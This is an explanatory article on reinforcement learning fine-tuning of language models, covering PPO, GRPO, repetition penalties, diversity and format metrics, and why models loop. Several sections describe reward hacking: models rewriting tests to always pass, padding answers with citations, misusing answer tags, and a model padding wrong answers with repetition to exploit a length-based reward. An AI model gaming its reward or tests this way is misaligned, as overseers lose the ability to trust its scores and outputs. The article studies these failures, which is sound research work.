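# Repetition Penalties, Output Diversity and Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning of Language Models

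## How does reinforcement learning fine-tuning work?

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. The model has already learned to continue text from a very large corpus and usually to imitate example answers. In this stage, the model generates answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers use the method to make chatbots more helpful and to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

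During reinforcement learning fine-tuning, models sometimes start repeating the same token, phrase or passage, often until the response reaches its length limit. Engineers can make the model less likely to choose tokens it has already used, or they can lower the reward for repetitive responses. Either remedy may also change how varied the outputs are and how reliably they follow a required format, such as JSON (a standard notation for structured data) or an answer between specified tags.

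### From logits to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network outputs one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature. Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At $T=1$ their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At $T=0.5$ the distribution sharpens to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at $T=2$ it flattens to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The generator draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

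Most systems also discard the least likely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p (or "nucleus") sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p=0.9$ and $T=1$, the first two tokens of the toy example have a combined probability of 0.91, so the last token is dropped and the other two are rescaled to 0.73 and 0.27. Repetition penalties also act at this point, by lowering the logits of tokens that have already appeared.

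The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over the next token. The sampler is the distribution that the text is actually drawn from, after temperature, truncation and penalties are applied. The two are identical at temperature 1 with no truncation or penalties, but they generally differ under other settings, even though both come from the same weights.

The entropy of a next-token distribution, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, measures how spread out the distribution is. It is low when one token has nearly all the probability. The toy distribution has an entropy of 0.83 nats at $T=1$ and 0.44 at $T=0.5$. The maximum for three tokens is 1.10 nats, when all are equally likely.

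### The training loop

A training step begins with a batch of prompts. For each prompt the sampler produces one or more rollouts, which are simply responses that the model writes during training so that something can score them. The score is the reward. The learner, the part of the system that updates the weights, then computes the policy's probability for every token in the rollouts and takes a gradient step. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, writes the core of the update as

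$$\Delta\theta \propto A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, $s_t$ is everything before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$. The gradient is the direction in weight space that makes the token more likely. $A_t$ is the advantage, meaning how much better the token or response did than some baseline. If it is positive the update makes the token more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.

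Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes the gradient estimate much less noisy. If every response earns a reward between 0.8 and 1, raw rewards push up the probability of every sampled response, even though only the small differences between rewards carry information. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled token. PPO and GRPO, the two main families of methods, differ mostly in how they compute the baseline.

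Every rollout also has a token cap, the length at which the system cuts it off. Caps have grown a lot. The work that introduced GRPO in 2024 used 1,024 tokens, while Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a collection of published training recipes, lists 32,768 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 20,480 for DAPO, a later GRPO recipe. A looping response can now run much longer before it reaches the cap, and when it does, the final answer is usually missing.

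### Where the reward comes from

A learned reward model is a neural network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states the usual assumption that a rater prefers answer $a_1$ to $a_0$ with probability $\sigma(R(a_1)-R(a_0))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $R$ is the score. The model can give a numerical score to any text, including text unlike anything in its training data.

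A rule-based checker is an ordinary program that compares the model's final answer with a known correct one. The answer typically has to be in a set format, such as in a box or between tags, so that the program can find it. Many recipes therefore add a reward for format to the reward for correctness, but *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) rewards only correctness, on the grounds that format rewards can hinder exploration. Developers also use a language model as a judge, which can assess qualities like clarity that are hard to put into a program.

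Reward hacking happens when training raises the measured reward without achieving what the reward was supposed to measure. *Countdown-Code* (2026) makes this definition exact with a task that has two rewards, a proxy that training can use and a true reward that stays hidden. The model writes a solution file, and a test file checks it. A response counts as a hack if the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0, which happens when the model rewrites the test to always pass or swaps the given numbers for easier ones.

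Rule-based checkers are nearly immune to reward hacking in plain mathematics because matching the right answer is close to the real goal, as *Countdown-Code* points out. They become exploitable when they check something slightly different from that goal. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) deliberately degraded an exact checker in seven ways. When one version tested only whether the evidence was sufficient, the model learned to pad its responses with citations. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes models that exploited answer tags on medical questions by revealing the answer early without detailed reasoning, or by putting the reasoning outside the tags meant for it.

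### PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO at OpenAI for simulated robots and Atari games. Generating data is expensive, so one would like to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, though, the policy is no longer the one that generated the data. PPO tracks the gap with an importance ratio, the probability of the sampled token under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one:

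$$w_t = \frac{p_t^{\text{new}}}{p_t^{\text{old}}}$$

The method then maximises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(w_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(w_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\right)\right]$$

with $\varepsilon$ around 0.2. Take a token whose old probability was 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops improving once the probability passes 0.12, so there is no incentive to push further on this batch. If the advantage is negative, the incentive to push down ends at 0.08. The minimum makes the limit one-sided: when an earlier step has moved a token in the wrong direction, the full gradient remains to bring it back.

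Clipping made a large difference in the original experiments. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit on the update. It only matters when the learner reuses data, however. As Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, of his course, points out, a single update per batch leaves every ratio at 1 and the clip never acts. (That assumes the recorded "old" probabilities belong to the policy and not to an altered sampler.)

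PPO gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that learns to predict the future reward from each point in a response. Write $V(s_t)$ for that prediction. The critic's error at each token is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at that token. The advantage is a sum of the current and later errors with shrinking weights, $A_t = \sum_l (\gamma\lambda)^l \delta_{t+l}$. Language-model training usually sets the discount $\gamma$ to 1, and $\lambda$ is typically about 0.95. If the critic expects 0.7 before a token and 0.4 after it, the error there is −0.3, and that token's advantage drops accordingly even if the response began well. PPO can in this way give different tokens of one response different advantages, as far as the critic is accurate. The price is memory. For a model with 7 billion parameters, Lambert counts four networks of about 14 GB each: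 the policy, the critic, the reward model and a frozen reference model.

The reference model is there for the KL penalty. It is usually a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, and the penalty is a charge for drifting away from it, in units of Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. PPO for language models subtracts the charge from the reward at every token:

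$$r_t = r_{\text{score}} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. The policy normally receives the score only at the last token. The 2017 paper also used a KL penalty, but it measured distance from the previous iteration's policy, which limits the size of each step but doesn't stop the policy from drifting far in one direction over many steps.

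### GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), by Shao, Wang and colleagues, introduced group relative policy optimisation, which removes the critic. For each prompt the sampler produces a group of $G$ responses, and the other members of the group supply the baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Every token in response $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$. The rest of the clipped objective is the same as PPO's, except that the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss instead of part of the reward. The original runs used 64 responses per question, a KL coefficient of 0.04 and one update per batch.

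Suppose a model gives four responses to one mathematics question, two right and two wrong, with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean reward is 0.5, and each reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1, −1. (Code that uses $G-1$ in the standard deviation gives ±0.87.) The update raises the probability of every token in the correct responses and lowers that of every token in the wrong ones, including any sensible steps before a wrong answer.

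If all four responses earn the same reward, whether they are all right or all wrong, every difference from the mean is zero. The formula would then divide zero by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantages zero. The reward therefore contributes nothing to the policy update for that prompt. *Reasoning Curriculum* discards such groups and keeps only those with at least one correct and one incorrect response.

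Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards within each group, the advantages depend on the pattern of differences between rewards and hardly at all on their size. Rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 give advantages of about +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, and rewards of 0.01, 0, 0, 0 give almost exactly the same advantages. Even a small bonus or penalty can therefore determine the advantages when the responses are otherwise tied.

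Common practice has moved away from the 2024 version of GRPO. Hugging Face's implementation sets the KL coefficient to zero by default, and its manual, *GRPO Trainer*, cites several studies that found the term unnecessary. The implementation also omits the original step of dividing each response's loss by its length, which introduces a length bias. The metrics it logs include average entropy, the share of responses cut off at the length cap, and the share of prompts whose responses all receive the same reward.

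### Measuring variety

"Diversity" covers at least two properties, and treating them as one causes a lot of confusion. Within-response diversity is how little a single response repeats itself. Across-response diversity is how much several responses to the same prompt differ.

The simplest measure of diversity within a response is the share of distinct n-grams, which is the number of different n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens) divided by the total number. Another is the compression ratio, which is the text's original size divided by its compressed size. It rises with redundancy because programs such as gzip shrink repetitive text more than varied text. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) uses this ratio on whole collections of text, but it also works on a single long response. *SPA* (2026) reports a gzip ratio in which lower values mean more redundancy,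 so it is worth checking which convention a paper uses. Longer texts look less diverse on distinct-n-gram measures, so using them to compare responses of different lengths means little.

There are more ways to measure diversity across responses. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) uses the Jaccard distance between the sets of bigrams (two-word runs) in each pair of responses, which is one minus the share of bigrams they have in common. This captures only wording. To compare meaning, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, convert each response into a vector with a sentence-embedding model and average the distance between all pairs. When questions have definite answers, one can count the distinct answers. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) did this and found fewer distinct answers after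 reinforcement learning than from the base model, even on questions the training had not yet solved.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. It increases with useful variety, but also with accuracy. Karouzos and colleagues tested models trained with reinforcement learning straight from the base model. On a set of school mathematics problems, these models got 49–61% right with one try and 94–97% with sixteen.

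Two small sets of responses to the prompt "Describe the sea" show that repetition within a response is distinct from diversity across responses. In set A, all three responses read "Grey waves fold over the cold harbour wall". In set B, one response is "blue" written eight times, another is "salt" written eight times and the third is "wind" written eight times.

| | Distinct bigrams within each response | Mean bigram Jaccard distance between responses |
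|---|---|---|
| Set A | 7 of 7 (100%) | 0 |
| Set B | 1 of 7 (14%) | 1 |

The outputs in set A are identical to each other, though none repeats itself. In set B, each output is repetitive but different from the others. A score that pools all the text in a set can't distinguish these two kinds of repetition. It is low for both sets, with 7 distinct bigrams out of 21 in set A and 3 out of 21 in set B.

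Real models show milder versions of set A. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) sampled many continuations of the same prompt from models trained with human feedback. On average, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60% of the continuations. The overlap stayed well above that of base models even with top-p adjusted to equalise n-gram diversity.

Different words do not guarantee different content either. On creative-writing prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that the lexical variety of an Olmo 3 model's outputs rose from 0.23 to 0.80 over post-training, while their semantic variety, measured by embedding distance, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Reinforcement learning was probably not the main cause of the fall, because averaged over fifteen tasks, the model lost most of its semantic variety earlier, when it learned to imitate example answers.

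### Measuring format

Format adherence is the share of responses that meet a required structure. For JSON, the loosest measure is the parse rate, the share of responses that a standard program can decode. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) also requires responses to match a schema, which specifies which fields should be present and their types. A response can parse without matching the schema, so figures from the two tests are not comparable.

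Neither test measures whether the content is right. *The Format Tax* (2026) ran six open models with and without grammar-constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the required syntax. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy, counted regardless of format, fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Correct answers can also fail a format check. In *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment software, the parser could decode only 298 of MiniMax-M3's 872 responses (34.2%), compared with at least 97.8% for every other system. A plain text search found exactly one verdict in each of the 872 responses, and 70% of those verdicts were correct.

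## How does a repetition penalty change what a model writes?

A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared, without changing the model's weights. The best-known version dates from 2019, when researchers were trying to explain why models that predict text well kept repeating the same sentence if decoding always picked the most likely next token.

### Why likely text loops

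In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens from GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters). They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, 73.66% of passages were repetitive, compared with 0.28% of human-written ones. Sampling from the full distribution reduced the rate to 0.22%, but much of the text was incoherent, because tens of thousands of tokens that are each unlikely together give the model a real chance of choosing a bad one. Narrowing the distribution increased repetition again. Allowing only the 40 most likely tokens gave a rate of 0.78%, and also lowering the temperature to 0.7 raised it to 8.86%.

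The loops come from a feedback effect called self-reinforcement, in which each appearance of a phrase makes the model assign a higher probability to repeating it. For example, "oranges" is more probable after "I love oranges. I love" than after a single "I love", because the context now contains a pattern to copy. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the effect by repeating a sentence up to 100 times in a model's context and recording the probability of every token in each copy. After one earlier copy, over 90% of tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The probabilities kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. Even strings of random words showed the effect, but the probabilities rose faster for sentences that were likely to begin with. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, so it is the most prone to loops.

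Random sampling helps a model escape a loop early on but hardly at all later, because the probability of each repeated token rises as the loop continues. Suppose the repeated sentence is ten tokens long. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the sampler reproduces the whole sentence with probability 0.35 and will probably leave the loop soon. At 0.99 per token, the probability of reproducing the sentence is 0.90, and at 0.999 it is 0.99.

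Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, point to the training data to explain why models reinforce their own repetition. They found a strong correlation between looping and the amount of repetition in the training text, and they greatly reduced looping by dropping the model's attention to repeated words during training. Xu and colleagues also reduced it by fine-tuning a model on artificially repeated sentences so that each copy made the next one less probable. Both results suggest that the tendency is in the weights. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which studies models that transcribe documents, likewise concludes that looping isn't only a decoding failure. A sampling penalty works around the tendency without removing it.

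### The multiplicative penalty

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced the standard repetition penalty along with a 1.63-billion-parameter Salesforce model. They wanted the accuracy of greedy decoding without its repetitive loops. If a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, a good model gives Canberra the highest probability, but random sampling will sometimes return Melbourne or Sydney. Their method divides the logit of every token already generated by a penalty $\rho$, then picks the most likely token. A penalty of about 1.2 gave a good balance between accuracy and avoiding repetition. They applied it only when generating text, not during training.

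Plain division has a flaw, because logits can be negative. Dividing −1 by 1.2 gives −0.83, which makes the token more likely. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, traces the usual remedy to a 2019 fix in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running language models. For a token that has already appeared, the rule is now

$$z_i' = \begin{cases} z_i/\rho & \text{if } z_i \ge 0 \\ z_i \cdot \rho & \text{if } z_i < 0 \end{cases}$$

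and the logits of all other tokens stay the same.

Suppose token A has already appeared and has a logit of 4, while B and C are new, with logits of 2 and 1. Without a penalty their probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. A penalty of 1.2 cuts A's logit to 3.33 and its probability to 0.735.

Now add 10 to all three logits. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the unpenalised probabilities are exactly the same as before. The penalised ones are not:

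| Constant added to every logit | Logits of A, B, C | A's logit after the penalty | A's probability before | A's probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 2, 1 | 3.33 | 0.844 | 0.735 |
| +10 | 14, 12, 11 | 11.67 | 0.844 | 0.344 |
| −5 | −1, −3, −4 | −1.20 | 0.844 | 0.816 |

With 10 added, B overtakes A and has a probability of 0.480. With 5 subtracted, the penalty has little effect. The penalty lowers a positive logit $z$ by $z(1-1/\rho)$ and a negative one by $|z|(\rho-1)$, so the size of the cut depends on how far the logit is from zero. A loses 2.33 in the second row of the table and only 0.20 in the third. But zero is an arbitrary reference point, because training determines the differences between logits and leaves their overall level mostly arbitrary.

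Logit levels vary widely between models. Hollows found that the share of already-used tokens with positive logits ranged from 17% on the smallest GPT-2 to 95% on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a coding model. The median logit of the most likely token was 13.3 on GPT-2 Large and 24.8 on the Qwen model. At those values, a penalty of 1.3 divides a used token's odds relative to any new token by about 20 on GPT-2 Large and about 300 on the Qwen model. On the smallest GPT-2, the median was −161. At that value, the same penalty lowers a used token's logit by 48, which in effect bans the token.

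Hollows also tested the effect of a constant by having each of five models generate text twice with a penalty of 1.3, once with 5 added to every logit and once with 5 subtracted. The two runs were identical without the penalty, as they should be, but 58–96% of the tokens differed with it. That range overstates how often the penalty changes a single choice, because once two texts diverge, nearly every later token differs too. Still, on four of the five models the first difference typically came within ten tokens.

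One repair is to apply the penalty to log-probabilities instead of raw logits. Log-probabilities are never positive, so the rule always multiplies, and a used token's probability $p$ becomes $p^\rho$ before rescaling. Adding a constant to every logit then has no effect. In the example, A falls from 0.844 to 0.839 in every row of the table. The drop is small because the log-probability of a confident choice is close to zero, so multiplying it does little, which is the drawback of this method. For a token with a probability of 0.0005 to become more likely than a looping token at 0.999, $\rho$ would have to be about 7,600. On six of seven models, Hollows found no setting up to 10 that suppressed repetition as much as a penalty of 1.3 on raw logits.

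Transformers applies the penalty to raw logits in ordinary sampling and to log-probabilities in beam search, which extends several candidate texts in parallel. Hollows lists fourteen other programs that use raw logits, including Ollama, which applies a penalty of 1.1 by default. A value recommended for one model or program therefore does not reliably indicate how strong the penalty will be on another.

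### Presence penalties, frequency penalties and n-gram bans

Two other common penalties subtract from the logit instead of dividing it. If token $i$ has appeared $c_i$ times, its logit becomes

$$z_i' = z_i - \alpha_{\text{pres}}\,[c_i > 0] - \alpha_{\text{freq}}\, c_i$$

where the bracket is 1 if the token has appeared at all and 0 otherwise. The presence penalty $\alpha_{\text{pres}}$ is a flat charge, and the frequency penalty $\alpha_{\text{freq}}$ grows with every use. A presence penalty of 1 takes A from 0.844 to 0.665, whatever constant one adds to the logits. In Hollows's test with added constants, this penalty changed none of the 40,000 tokens compared on each model.

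The frequency penalty has a different problem, because it grows each time a token is used. At a setting of 0.3, a token loses 3 logits after ten uses, which divides its odds relative to an unused token by about 20. A comma easily appears a hundred times in a long piece of reasoning, and by then it has lost 30 logits, so the model can practically never write it again.

An n-gram ban is the strictest rule. If the last $n-1$ tokens have occurred before, the sampler sets the logit of any token that followed them to minus infinity, so no run of $n$ tokens can appear twice. With $n=3$ and each word counted as one token, a text that has mentioned New York City cannot use that name again. Xu and colleagues object that such rules penalise repetition whether or not the text needs it, since names and set phrases recur naturally in long documents.

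vLLM, a program that many developers use to run language models, offers yet another option. It can stop a response once the same n-gram has repeated a chosen number of times. This saves computation and leaves the probabilities alone, but the response still ends without an answer.

These rules also differ in which text they count. According to vLLM's documentation, its repetition penalty counts tokens in both the prompt and the response, while its presence and frequency penalties count only the response. The Transformers code that Hollows quotes penalises every token in the model's input sequence, which normally includes the prompt for a model that continues a prompt. When a good answer has to reuse words from the prompt, such as a variable name, a patient's drug or a field name from a requested schema, those words are penalised before the model has written anything. Counting the prompt also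 makes the multiplicative penalty stronger on long prompts, because they contain more different tokens.

vLLM permits all three penalties together. vLLM's code first applies the multiplicative one and then subtracts the other two, so a token that the response has already used can receive three separate cuts.

### Benefits and costs when generating text

At moderate strength, the multiplicative penalty stops loops, at least in small models. Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023), in *Penalty Decoding*, added it to greedy decoding on GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, and saw a diversity score rise from 20 to 99 out of 100. The penalty also raised MAUVE, a measure of how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing, from 27 to 81. Plain top-p sampling reached 94.5, so by this measure text with almost no repetition can still be less humanlike than ordinary sampled text.

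Part of the shortfall came from penalising words that had last appeared much earlier in the text. Zhu and colleagues therefore penalised only words that appeared in the latest 100 tokens, and added a rule against ending too early. MAUVE then rose to 95.4, while the diversity score barely changed. Human raters preferred the result to top-p sampling by 76% to 24%, although they judged only 50 samples. About 44% of the tokens in these texts differed from the model's first choice, so the penalty was changing far more than occasional loops.

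The rule against early endings was necessary because strong penalties shorten the text. The marker that ends a response appears only once, at the end, so a penalty that counts only the response never lowers its logit. As more ordinary tokens are penalized, the end marker becomes relatively more likely. In a chat, if the program also counts the prompt, earlier turns may contain the same end marker. The penalty then lowers the marker's logit from the start, which tends to make the response longer. *SweCTRL-Mini* (2023) found that stronger penalties made the lengths of a small Swedish model's texts vary more, until the variation levelled off.

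Some tokens have to repeat, such as spaces and full stops in ordinary prose, or brackets and quotation marks in code and JSON. Hollows measured serious damage to JSON at a penalty of 1.3. A word-level penalty applies equally to necessary brackets and to needlessly repeated sentences. It may even suppress the brackets more, because a token in a loop often scores so far above the alternatives that it can remain the top choice after the penalty.

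### The LZ penalty

Reasoning models make the problem harder because they write thousands of tokens before answering. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali et al., 2025) reports that recent chat models mostly no longer need a repetition penalty, but open reasoning models still loop at low temperatures. It also shows Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in 2025, looping in the coding tool Cursor.

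The two standard penalties fail in different ways on long reasoning. The multiplicative penalty lowers a token's score by the same factor whether the token has appeared once or a thousand times, so a loop that continues despite the penalty never faces a stronger one. The frequency penalty keeps growing, but in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, Ginart and colleagues saw one token repeat until its penalty became too large, and then another token start repeating in its place.

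Their alternative borrows from file compression. Lempel-Ziv compressors, the family behind gzip, replace a passage that has occurred before with a short reference giving its length and how far back it lies. Text that extends such a match therefore costs very few extra bits, while a token with no match costs many. The LZ penalty computes this cost for every possible next token and adds it to the logit:

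$$z_i' = z_i + \alpha \Delta_i$$

$$\Delta_i = \begin{cases} \log_2 N & \text{if } i \text{ is not in the window} \\ \log_2 \delta & \text{if } i \text{ occurs at distance } \delta \text{ but does not extend the match} \\ \log_2\!\left(1+\frac{d-l-1}{l\,d}\right) - 1 & \text{if } i \text{ extends a match of length } l \text{ at distance } d \end{cases}$$

$N$ is the vocabulary size and $\alpha$ is the strength. The method looks for matches between the latest 32 tokens and the 512 before them. Older tokens have no effect, so the penalty doesn't build up over a long response as the frequency penalty does. Because the penalty is added to the logits, shifting every logit by the same constant doesn't change the result.

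With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and the recommended strength of 0.15, a token absent from the window gains 2.55. A token that occurs at distance 100 without continuing a match gains 1.00, which is 1.55 less than the absent token. A token that would prolong a loop by continuing a ten-token match at distance 50 loses 0.13, which puts it 2.68 below the absent token.

Ginart and colleagues tested the LZ penalty on QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with a limit of 24,000 tokens per response. The questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. They detected loops with a language model judge and a search for any string that repeated at least 20 times. With the LZ penalty they found effectively no loops at any temperature, including greedy decoding, and no loss of accuracy. The best setting of the multiplicative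 penalty still left up to about 4% of responses looping at low temperatures, and the frequency penalty did badly even at low strengths. Raising the multiplicative penalty to 1.5, the highest value they tried, did not solve the problem, and about 45% of the smaller model's greedy responses on GPQA were degenerate at that setting.

The LZ penalty is mild for such a strong result. It can shift one token relative to another by at most about 2.7 logits, which changes their odds by a factor of 15. Under greedy decoding, a new token can therefore overtake one that prolongs a loop only if it already has at least a fifteenth of that token's probability. The penalty could not break a well-established loop in which each token has a probability of 0.999. It presumably works by steering the text elsewhere during the first few repeats, before self-reinforcement makes the next token nearly certain.

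The penalty also slows generation only slightly, by 0.55% on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 0.03% on one with 32 billion. The evidence for it is limited, however, because its inventors ran the tests themselves, on two models and two sets of questions. They settled on 0.15 after finding 0.1 sometimes too weak and 0.2 sometimes too strong, which leaves little room for error on a new model. They also expect it to do worse when a user wants repetition, as in a request to write the letter "a" a hundred times.

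### One response at a time

All these rules count tokens within a single context. If a program samples eight responses to the same prompt, the penalty on the eighth doesn't depend on what the first seven contain. With greedy decoding, all eight would be identical, with or without a penalty.

A repetition penalty can even make a common response more common. No word occurs twice in the earlier example, "Grey waves fold over the cold harbour wall". If each word is one token and the penalty ignores the prompt, it lowers the probability of only the words already written. This raises the probability of every other word, including the next one in the sentence. A model that tended to answer "Describe the sea" with this line would therefore become slightly more likely to do so.

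## Why do models learn to repeat themselves during training?

A model can loop before reinforcement learning starts, because each copy of a phrase makes the next copy more probable. Training can then make loops more common. The reward may rise with length, and repetition is an easy way to write more. The judge that assigns the reward may fail to detect redundancy, so a repetitive response scores as well as a varied one. Loops may also bring no reward and come instead from earlier training, an optimisation run that has gone wrong, or a loss that excludes the responses containing them.

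Repetition counts as reward hacking only if it raises the measured reward. Fixing a flaw in the reward can't remove repetition that the flaw did not cause.

### Comparing rewards

A simple test is to compare the rewards of repeating and non-repeating responses to the same prompt. Suppose the policy repeats itself on some prompt with probability $q$. Repeating responses earn $R_{\text{rep}}$ on average and the others earn $R_{\text{non}}$, so the expected reward is

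$$J = q\,R_{\text{rep}} + (1-q)\,R_{\text{non}}$$

If a single adjustable number $\phi$ controls $q$ through the logistic function, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi} = q(1-q)\,(R_{\text{rep}} - R_{\text{non}})$$

The direct gradient from the reward has the same sign as the gap between the two averages and is small when repetition is rare. With a gap of −0.5, the gradient is −0.125 if half the responses repeat and only about −0.01 if 2% do. A real policy has billions of weights, so updates that improve something else can also change $q$, and the formula omits these side effects.

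If responses that repeat themselves receive higher rewards than those that don't, without being better, the model is hacking the reward. If they receive equal or lower rewards, something other than the reward must be making repetition more common.

When repetition does earn more reward, comparing the repetitive responses with non-repetitive ones of the same length shows why. If the advantage disappears, the reward favours length, but if it remains, the judge is rewarding the repetition itself.

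Models may loop mostly when they are stuck, so repetitive and non-repetitive responses can differ in more than repetition. A cleaner comparison is to score a single response, delete or insert repeated passages, and score it again. The scores should include everything that enters the reward during training, such as length bonuses and the KL penalty.

### Rewards that rise with length

The clearest case of profitable repetition comes from mathematics. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, used PPO to train models on 7,500 competition problems. The models had first learned to imitate long solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model. With a plain reward of 1 for each correct answer, responses grew until they hit the context limit and accuracy collapsed. The researchers then designed a "cosine reward" that depends on length:

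$$R(L) = r_L + \frac{r_0 - r_L}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

$L$ is the length of the response and $L_{\max}$ is the token cap. The reward is $r_0$ at length zero and approaches $r_L$ near the cap. (The formula in the paper's appendix swaps these two values, which would reverse the incentives that the text describes.) For correct answers, the reward starts at 2 and falls to 1. For wrong answers, it starts at −10 and rises to 0. A response that reaches the cap gets −10. With the cap of 14,336 tokens used in these runs, the values are:

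| Length in tokens | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | −10.00 |
| 3,584 | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just under 14,336 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 14,336 (cut off) | −10.00 | −10.00 |

The falling reward for correct answers favours concise solutions. The rising reward for wrong answers is meant to make the model think for longer about problems it can't yet solve. But the formula depends only on length and correctness, so useless text gets the same reward as useful text.

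Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of answering correctly, and padding leaves $p$ unchanged. Any padding that takes an amount $d$ off the reward for a correct answer adds $10d$ to the reward for a wrong one. The expected gain is

$$10d(1-p) - dp = d(10 - 11p)$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is below 10/11, or about 91%. Going from length zero to just under the cap makes $d$ equal to 1. Padding is then worth up to 7.8 on a problem that the model solves 20% of the time, but only 1.2 on one that it solves 80% of the time.

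The experiments fit this calculation. With enough training, Llama-3.1-8B began to lengthen its responses to hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It used the word "alternatively", which Yeo and colleagues counted as a sign that the model was trying another approach, less often. They also found that low training accuracy led to more repetition, which then required a stronger penalty to stop.

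Any padding would raise the reward, and repetition is probably just the easiest kind to produce, since a phrase that has already appeared several times needs hardly any change in the weights to appear again. The KL penalty is also unlikely to prevent repetition. Once a phrase has repeated many times, the policy and the reference model probably both give the next repeated token a probability near 1, so the penalty for that token is close to zero.

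The test gives a clear answer here even without published rewards for individual responses, because the formula determines them. A wrong answer of 3,584 tokens earns −8.54. If the model repeats a passage until the response is 10,752 tokens long and then gives the same wrong answer, it earns −1.46. A non-repeating wrong answer of the same length also earns −1.46, so the advantage comes entirely from length. But a loop that runs to the cap earns −10, so this reward can't explain why a model would keep looping until it is cut off.

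Changing the values of the cosine reward changed response lengths as expected. In one variant, the reward for a correct answer rose with length from 0 to 10, and wrong answers always earned 0. Responses became much longer despite a repetition penalty, and the model became worse at finishing within its context window. Lowering the reward for correct answers relative to wrong ones also produced longer responses. Yeo and colleagues interpret this as a learned aversion to risk, in which the model needs more confidence before it stops to answer when a correct answer earns less.

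### Charging the repeated tokens

Their remedy was to add a repetition penalty to the reward. A program checks each response for runs of 40 tokens that have already occurred in it, and gives every token in the later copy a reward of −0.05. Penalties from overlapping runs do not add up, so no token is penalized by more than 0.05. Adding a token to a wrong answer increases the cosine reward by at most about 0.0011, so the penalty is around 46 times larger than the incentive to lengthen the answer. It applies only to exact copies, though, so a model could avoid it by changing a word or two each time.

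Yeo and colleagues compared two training runs, one with the penalty and one without. Both started from the same fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and used the cosine reward. The run with the penalty produced shorter responses and did better on later benchmarks. This supports the view that much of the added length was useless, although the evidence comes from only two runs.

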